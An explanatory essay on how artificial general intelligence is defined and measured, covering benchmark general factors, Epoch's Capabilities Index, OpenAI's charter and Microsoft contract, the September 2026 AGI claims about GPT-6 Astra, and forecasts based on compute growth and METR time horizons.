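As further support, Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. This comparison is weak because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made it.

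Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that their total score could mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores. That seems better than any single average, because different uses require different abilities. For example, a personal assistant needs long-term memory, which a translator may not need.

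### Whether AI models have a general factor

A single score would lose less information if models that were strong in one ability tended to be strong in others, as people tend to be. Ilić and Gignac looked for this pattern in language models, using scores on 12 tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They began with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, leaving 591.

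Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Factor analysis found a strong general factor and a smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. Models with more weights scored higher on both factors, but with diminishing returns. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results.

However, the 591 models may be less independent than 591 people. The final round of filtering compared models' names and sizes, so two models with different names could still have come from the same original network. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or *achievement*, meaning what a model has already learned.

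*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a similar result for newer and harder benchmarks. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated missing scores from those of similar models, then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This sum, called the first component, accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

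The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored highly on it were good at using computers to carry out tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than expected from their general level. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with a 2023 analysis by Burnell and others, which found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

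### What a common factor can and can't show

Epoch suggests two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once.

Benchmark scores could look much the same whether AI models draw on one general ability or on separately trained skills. Suppose three companies each train a model on three unrelated skills, one of which is chess. The first company spends 1 unit on each skill, the second spends 2 and the third spends 3, and each unit adds 20 points. Their models score 20, 40 and 60 respectively in every skill, so the skills correlate perfectly across the models. But if one company spent more on chess alone, only its chess score would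 improve.

Size and release date can have the same effect. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer models likewise tend to have more compute, more data and better training methods. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Epoch AI cautions that comparisons spanning many years inflate such correlations, because models built years apart differ on almost any task. Shared training data can also raise the correlations, since one large collection of web text contains material relevant to many benchmarks.

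Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which suggests the same conclusion, but they might do so even if skills transferred well.

A general factor is also weak evidence of breadth. Factor analysis explains differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. If every model scored zero for long-term memory, scores on that test would not vary and would have no effect on the factor. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer, animals that lack the full range of human abilities.

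Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "AGI" for the statistical pattern itself, whatever the level of ability. This would match how psychologists use "general intelligence" for people, but a group of quite weak models could then have AGI, which is far from what most people mean by the term.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses the same pattern to build its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark's expected scores follow an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

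expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steep the curve is. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score about 88%. This lets Epoch compare an early model with a recent one even if they share no useful benchmark, because models released in between were tested on both the older and the newer benchmarks.

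Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126 in March 2023, Gemini 3 Pro 153 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 162 in June 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 17 points a year between the last two. The second rate covers less than seven months, though, and each of the two later estimates could be off by two or three points.

Points on the index are harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model's assumptions determine the spacing. A steady rise therefore shows that new AI models keep beating older ones on a broad set of tests, but not that ability is growing at a constant rate. No value on the scale marks the breadth of human ability, either. The index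 covers whatever researchers have chosen to test, which keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July 2026.

### Uneven abilities in 2026

Researchers often describe AI abilities as *jagged*, meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people would find no harder. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, led the company's overall index by 3 points and had the highest accuracy yet on its test of factual knowledge. But GPT-5.5 hallucinated more often than other leading models, meaning that it gave more false answers when it should have declined to answer.

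GPT-5.5 also scored only 0.43% on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games that spring, though it led many other tests. The general factor did not predict this large gap.

Such gaps suggest that strength in the areas people have tested doesn't guarantee strength in the next one. They are poor evidence that language models can never do something, because they can close quickly, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the same games showed by September.

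### Which human abilities should count

Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of McGrew's 16 broad abilities because they are physical or sensory, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in 2026 that leaving out physical and social abilities is arbitrary.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already explained that they left out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. This reasoning has some merit, since people who become paralysed don't become less intelligent. But moving well also takes mental work, such as judging how hard to grip an egg. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Leaving out movement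 therefore removes an area where machines have been weak. The exclusion is also inconsistent, because the ten areas include reaction time and how fast a system can move a mouse pointer.

The reply to criticism about social abilities is that the test covers them in its other areas. Empathy falls under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under vision, and working out what other people believe under reasoning. This answers the criticism that the test ignores social ability, but not the criticism that it gives it little weight. Working out other people's beliefs is worth only 2 points out of 100, so a system could fail completely at it and still score 98.

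*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the CHC model but gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. A chatbot that averaged 80 on the mental tests and 0 on the physical ones would score 40 overall. Scoring based on the CHC model can therefore give movement no weight or half the weight, so the model alone doesn't determine how much movement should count.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a framework from Google DeepMind with a different list of ten:

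- eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning;
- two that combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Social ability is a separate faculty on this list, and generation includes control of a body or robot. Speed is not listed separately, because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues leave touch and smell for later because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

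To address the lack of a human comparison, they would also give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Each system's profile would show the percentage of people it beat in each faculty, with no overall score. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so an agent's saved notes could count as memory. People would get the same tools.

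Reaching the human median in every ability is a demanding standard for an AI system, and most people would not meet it. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, which is near the average for human tests, the proportion would be one in eleven.

So far, the framework includes only profiles of hypothetical systems. Good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to create new ones.

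A deeper objection is that tests made for people may not measure the same thing in machines. The *ADELE technical blog* compares this to children and adults needing different tests. In people, the ability to remember a string of digits correlates with wider mental abilities, but a cheap computer can store a billion digits and do nothing else on the list.

Hendrycks and colleagues use humans as their model because, they argue, people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to start from human abilities, but it doesn't show that each test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have useful abilities people lack. They also say researchers still need to find out how weakness in any one faculty affects performance on real tasks.

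## OpenAI's economic definition, the Microsoft contract and the claim that AGI has arrived

Tests of separate mental abilities don't show how well a system would do an actual job. OpenAI instead defines AGI by the work a system can do. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this wording had not changed since at least March 2019.

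OpenAI's economic definition of AGI is the best-known attempt to measure generality by the range of economic work a system can do. For several years, parts of the company's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both said that AGI had arrived.

### What the charter's words leave open

The charter's definition doesn't clearly require a general system, because it refers to "systems" in the plural. One program that did most jobs would satisfy it. Read literally, it would also cover thousands of specialized systems that each did one job. Machines now do much of the work that people did by hand in 1800, and nobody calls tractors and looms a general intelligence. The charter excludes them because they aren't highly autonomous, but a similar collection of autonomous machines might qualify.

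Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that "highly autonomous" is a separate requirement from breadth. The system has to work without a person directing every action, but the charter doesn't specify how much supervision is acceptable. An accountant who has to check every figure in an AI-prepared tax return is still doing much of the work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that people must keep oversight and control of AI forever. That is compatible with the charter if "autonomous" describes what a system could do unsupervised, but not if it describes how people use it.

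"Outperform humans" could refer to the average worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues matched the definition to the 99th percentile, but the charter gives no percentile and doesn't specify whether the comparison concerns quality, speed or cost. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6 Astra model did a job search in 2 minutes 51 seconds that would take a person five hours. That is about 100 times faster, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of the vacancies. A translation program could also take over most translation because it is cheap, without translating better than a professional.

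"Economically valuable work" seems to include physical work, since OpenAI's charter makes no exception for it. Gubrud's 1997 definition certainly did, because one of his examples was running a mine. But Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive tasks", done as well as or better than a human. Those small changes make AGI much easier to reach, because a system with no body could qualify and would only have to match people rather than outperform them. A measure based on wages would also leave out valuable unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

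### Tasks, wages and whole jobs

Whether an AI system outperforms people at "most" work depends on what is counted. Suppose a small economy has 100 kinds of task. Employers pay $3 million a year in wages for 70 office tasks and $7 million for the other 30, which are nursing, building and repair tasks. Every job includes some office tasks and some of the others. An AI system outperforms people at all the office tasks but can't do any of the others.

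| What we count | Share the system can do | Is it "most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 70 of 100, or 70% | yes |
| Wages | $3 million of $10 million, or 30% | no |
| Whole jobs | none, or 0% | no |

The system is AGI by the first count and not by the other two, although nothing about it has changed.

Another problem with counting wages is that successful automation changes them. If competition from the AI cuts spending on office tasks to $1 million, the total will fall to $8 million and the system's share will drop from 30% to 12.5%. Anyone using wages to decide whether AGI had arrived would have to choose in advance which year's wages to count, and the charter doesn't name a year.

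These ambiguities do little harm in a mission statement. They matter much more when two companies sign a contract that depends on the term.

### What an AGI declaration would have changed

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". This meant, according to Willison, that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft went on to invest more than $13 billion and that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Observers saw this power as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

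The companies had apparently also agreed on a financial definition. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI gave investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to the documents, those profits total about $100 billion. Neither company gave this figure in its public statements about the partnership in October 2025 or April 2026.

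The threshold makes sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay them in full. But it is a very poor measure of generality. A program that only designed profitable drugs could meet it, while a system that did every kind of work might not if OpenAI gave it away and earned nothing from it.

In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI didn't name the panel's members or publish the definition they would use. Verification would still have had large financial consequences, but Microsoft would no longer have lost access to OpenAI's models.

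In a joint statement from February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later, they amended the agreement again, and both published the same main terms (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026).

| Provision | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technology can do, up to a total cap |
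| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models developed after AGI | through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud | until AGI, with some exceptions | ended; OpenAI can use any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned |

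Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, because the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that Brockman told reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", which supports Willison's conclusion. OpenAI's April statement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so the public record doesn't show what happened to the research rights. But declaring AGI no longer has its main commercial consequences, and OpenAI and Microsoft no longer need to agree on what AGI is.

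### Two tests of paid work

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, an attempt to measure economic breadth directly across 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or writing a patient's care plan. An AI system receives the instructions and any supporting files, then produces a document, spreadsheet, presentation or other piece of work. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the result with a human expert's version without knowing which is which.

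The usual score is the percentage of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This standard is easier to meet than the charter's "outperform" because ties count. For example, a model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45% scores 55%, even though it loses more often than it wins.

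The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results. Its developers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects accounted for only a little over 1% of the money that clients had paid for all 240, so counting tasks and counting payments give different results in real data too.

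The gap between 47.6% and 2.5% can't be due to a year of progress, since the two tests appeared about a month apart. Several differences in design help to explain it:

- GDPval favours office documents, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects needed video, audio or three-dimensional designs.
- GDPval tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects took nearly 29.
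- GDPval's authors wrote self-contained tasks for a test. The freelance projects came from a market, where clients wanted a complete set of files they could use.

Task length alone can have a large effect on success rates. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a 60-step task about 5% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real agents can notice and fix some errors, but it shows how the same system could look nearly as good as a professional on one test and almost useless on another.

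Even a perfect score on both tests would not show whether a system met the charter's definition. Neither test includes physical work, and Tech Trenches points out that GDPval's one-off tasks demand less than jobs that people hold for months. An employee also has to find out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and remember what went wrong last time.

These results also can't show how GPT-6 Astra would do. The Remote Labor Index figures are from 2025, and according to Tech Trenches, OpenAI left GDPval out of both Astra's launch announcement and its system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also noted the omission. This left the AGI claim without a result from OpenAI's most relevant test, though it isn't evidence that Astra did badly.

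OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* did report other measures of professional work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. On a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. These are large improvements, but a model that scores 41.4% on automating workflows is hard to describe as outperforming people at most work.

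### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman ended a briefing for journalists with the words quoted in the title. He told them he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Brockman's other remarks were more tentative. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the same briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In the Stratechery interview, given before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Formosa Deportiva quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,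 as saying a few days earlier that the term was "at best" very poorly defined and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was more direct, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and announced that 400,000 more were coming, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he had deleted an earlier version of the post that gave the number of processors used in training as 300,000.

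This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). If AGI had already arrived with those agents, Astra can't have marked its arrival. Huang may have meant that Astra was better evidence, but he didn't explain what he was measuring in either announcement.

### The AGI Society's comparison

Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so the Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed.

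Some of these tests are decades old. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. For both, the Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models rather than tests of Astra, though that evidence may be a reasonable guide to Astra.

Other proposals require work in the physical world. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His test is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it counts jobs explicitly. A language model without a robot can't make the coffee or do the physical part of most jobs.

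The Society also cites results on mathematics, computer use, software engineering and professional work, and Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games under the more favourable of two test conditions. It finds evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence but says that nobody has directly tested Astra on other components. Because there is no accepted test for AGI, the comparison can't give a single answer.

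The plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter affects what counts as evidence of AGI. For example, within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to put it into a form that a computer could check. Independent mathematicians still had to examine it. The proof may count as evidence of AGI if the term applies to everything OpenAI has built, but it is much weaker evidence that Astra alone qualifies.

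OpenAI's launch figures also make it hard to see why Astra in particular should mark a boundary. On Artificial Analysis's broad index of AI abilities, OpenAI listed Astra at 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, while Fable 5.1 scored 65%. Astra led on many other tests, including several of computer use and advanced mathematics, but if the standard is overall breadth, at least one rival had a similar claim.

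### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed instead to a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, for a bet in December 2024.

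Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose ten tasks that become roughly more difficult:

- four for ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate biographies and obituaries to the standard of the New York Times, and learning almost any new video game within hours;
- two for experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code;
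- four for people at the limits of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed to exclude physical tasks, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics.

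The bet deals with specialist systems better than the charter does. Ten completely separate programs can't win it, but developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest up to about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges can also consider how general the successful systems are.

According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two of the ten tasks. Marcus has a stake in the bet, and the panel hasn't ruled, but the available evidence falls well short of eight tasks. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is relevant to the video game task, although ARC-AGI-3 uses small, simple games. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of converting proofs, but Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system should succeed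 on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 186 apart. The previous limit was 240. This is an original result, but the task requires a paradigm-shifting discovery with little or no human involvement.

Passing the test would be much stronger evidence for generality than failing it would be against it. A system that could do the six easier tasks would still have to do two of the four hardest to pass, and very few people could do even one of those. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and adds that Marcus had helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. The objection is fair if Marcus meant that a system with fewer than eight successes can't be AGI, but the original bet makes only the weaker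 claim that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

This disagreement is partly about how good a general system has to be. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. Goertzel considers the human level "an arbitrary point", and he and other pioneers of the field always expected machines to pass it.

### Which meanings of "general" Astra satisfies

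Goertzel and Bach are useful judges because they wanted to build AGI long before the term became a commercial slogan. Neither was ready to call current machines AGI. Goertzel found no creativity in Astra, while Bach wants a machine that learns better than a person from less text and doesn't need vast computing power for simple questions.

Bach is asking for a general learner, while Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with the first language models, means a general system. Their opinions are compatible once we separate the two meanings, and the same applies to many of the arguments about Astra.

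| Meaning of "general" | Does Astra satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| General method | This describes the way OpenAI trained Astra, not the finished model. |
| General system | Yes, but so did much earlier language models. |
| General learner | It learned unfamiliar games efficiently. Nobody has shown that it can learn most human skills as well, and it fails Bach's stricter standard. |
| Human breadth | Not established. It is strong in many areas, but the launch results don't cover the full range of human mental abilities. |
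| Universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate its score exactly, and good results in a sample of environments would not settle the question. |
| Economic breadth | Not established for office work. It fails if physical work counts and the system has no robot body. |

Astra's score for long-term memory would depend on whether the tester counted its harness, such as OpenAI's coding program Codex. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when a conversation becomes too long to process at once, and it can search the earlier parts.

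Later criticism has focused on reliability and test conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. This seems too strong for ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI says the two settings it changed were not specific to the test. By the time of that article, OpenAI had also abandoned plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. A company may have to supervise a powerful system more closely than a weaker one, so greater ability doesn't automatically bring the autonomy that the charter requires.

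### Commercial interest and a gradual threshold

Huang had a commercial reason to announce AGI, since he sells the chips that companies use to build it. Marcus raised this conflict of interest immediately, and TechSpot wrote that both of Huang's announcements sounded like attempts to sell more chips. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that companies such as OpenAI first used "AGI" for a machine that would rival human intelligence and later made the term central to their marketing.

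The history of the Microsoft contract partly supports this explanation. Tech Trenches points out that Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the companies stopped linking payments to technological progress. He could then speak loosely without starting a dispute over billions of dollars. Yet OpenAI had more to gain from a declaration under the old terms, when verified AGI would have ended its payments to Microsoft. The order of events is also weak evidence by itself, because Astra wasn't ready in April.

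Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the caution OpenAI expressed at the same time, although a firm can benefit from appearing responsible as well as powerful. Altman dismissed the term, and the company admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web.

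Another explanation is that AI has become more general without a sudden change that would mark AGI's arrival. OpenAI's results fit this well. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on automating workflows, but improved only from 59.9% to 60.3% on a life science test and from 90.4% to 91.5% on a test of finding information online. Someone who cares most about computer use might see a new era, while a biologist might notice little difference. Brockman's uncertainty about which model crossed the threshold is reasonable if different people would draw the line at different models.

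A claim that AGI has arrived needs a definition of AGI, even if the change was gradual. Children become adults gradually, but voting laws still set a minimum age. Brockman could have named a set of tasks, a standard of performance and a level of supervision, then shown which models met them. Without those details, he and Huang could choose when to declare that AGI had arrived, and their companies had a commercial interest in timing the declaration to the launch of a new model.

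## What the bitter lesson and the forecasts say about how near AGI is

When Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September 2026, many forecasters still expected it to be years away. People who think the wait will be short often appeal to the bitter lesson. General methods that exploit compute have won again and again, they argue, and compute keeps growing, so AGI must be near. But Sutton's essay gives no date for AGI and no standard for deciding whether a machine is general. The argument needs four premises:

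1. Scalable general methods win in the long run.
2. Compute will keep growing fast.
3. A method that exists today will keep improving with compute and won't level off too early.
4. The threshold for "general" lies within reach of that improvement.

The history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision is evidence only for the claim that scalable methods outperform others. Sutton also assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper, but he bases that on Moore's law, and old chess programs don't help predict how many chips people will build in 2030.

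The imaginary learning program that overtook expert knowledge at 60 points shows how much the other premises matter. It started at 20 and gained 10 points each time compute doubled. If a score of 70 counts as general, the program needs five doublings, which take two and a half years if compute doubles every six months and seven and a half years if it doubles every 18 months. If the threshold is 100, the program needs four or 12 years. If it levels off at 65, it still beats expert knowledge, as Sutton would predict, but never becomes general.

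### How long compute can keep growing

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. Better chips account for only part of that growth. If computation per dollar doubles every 18 months, as Sutton assumed in the Sequoia Capital interview, a fixed budget buys about 1.6 times as much computation each year, and developers have to multiply their spending by about 2.6 a year to make up the difference. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to about $115 billion in five years.

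Companies have so far been willing to pay. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of what the US economy produced in 2025. Chips are a similar problem. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, and Huang has promised 400,000 more. If the new processors are equally fast and OpenAI uses all of them for one run, they will cover little more than a year of growth at the old pace.

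Electricity may be a tighter limit, because power stations take years to build. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If chip efficiency doubles every 18 months and one site has to supply 4.1 times as much computation every year, that site would need more than 6,000 megawatts after two years and about 16,000 after three. Developers can spread training over several sites, so another few years of fast growth are plausible. Ten more years is much harder to believe, because it would mean more than a million times today's compute.

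Slower growth in compute would matter less if better algorithms made up for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

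Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with rivals. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's tracking, the industry's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on Epoch's index since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This is at most a modest acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this.

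### What METR's task lengths measure

The best-known evidence that present methods keep improving is METR's graph of task lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs. METR gives models many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

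chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not the time the model spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

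The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page, reported no sign of a slowdown as of May 2026, but described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

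Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who read the graph as a forecast of when AI will replace knowledge workers. METR itself lists several reasons not to read it that way. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends that started from very different levels. The human times also come from people new to the task. An employee who knows the company's code might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of that employee's work.

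The choice of scale causes another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would appear to speed up as their horizons crossed this range. But the leading models had already passed it by 2025, so it can't explain their fast progress since then.

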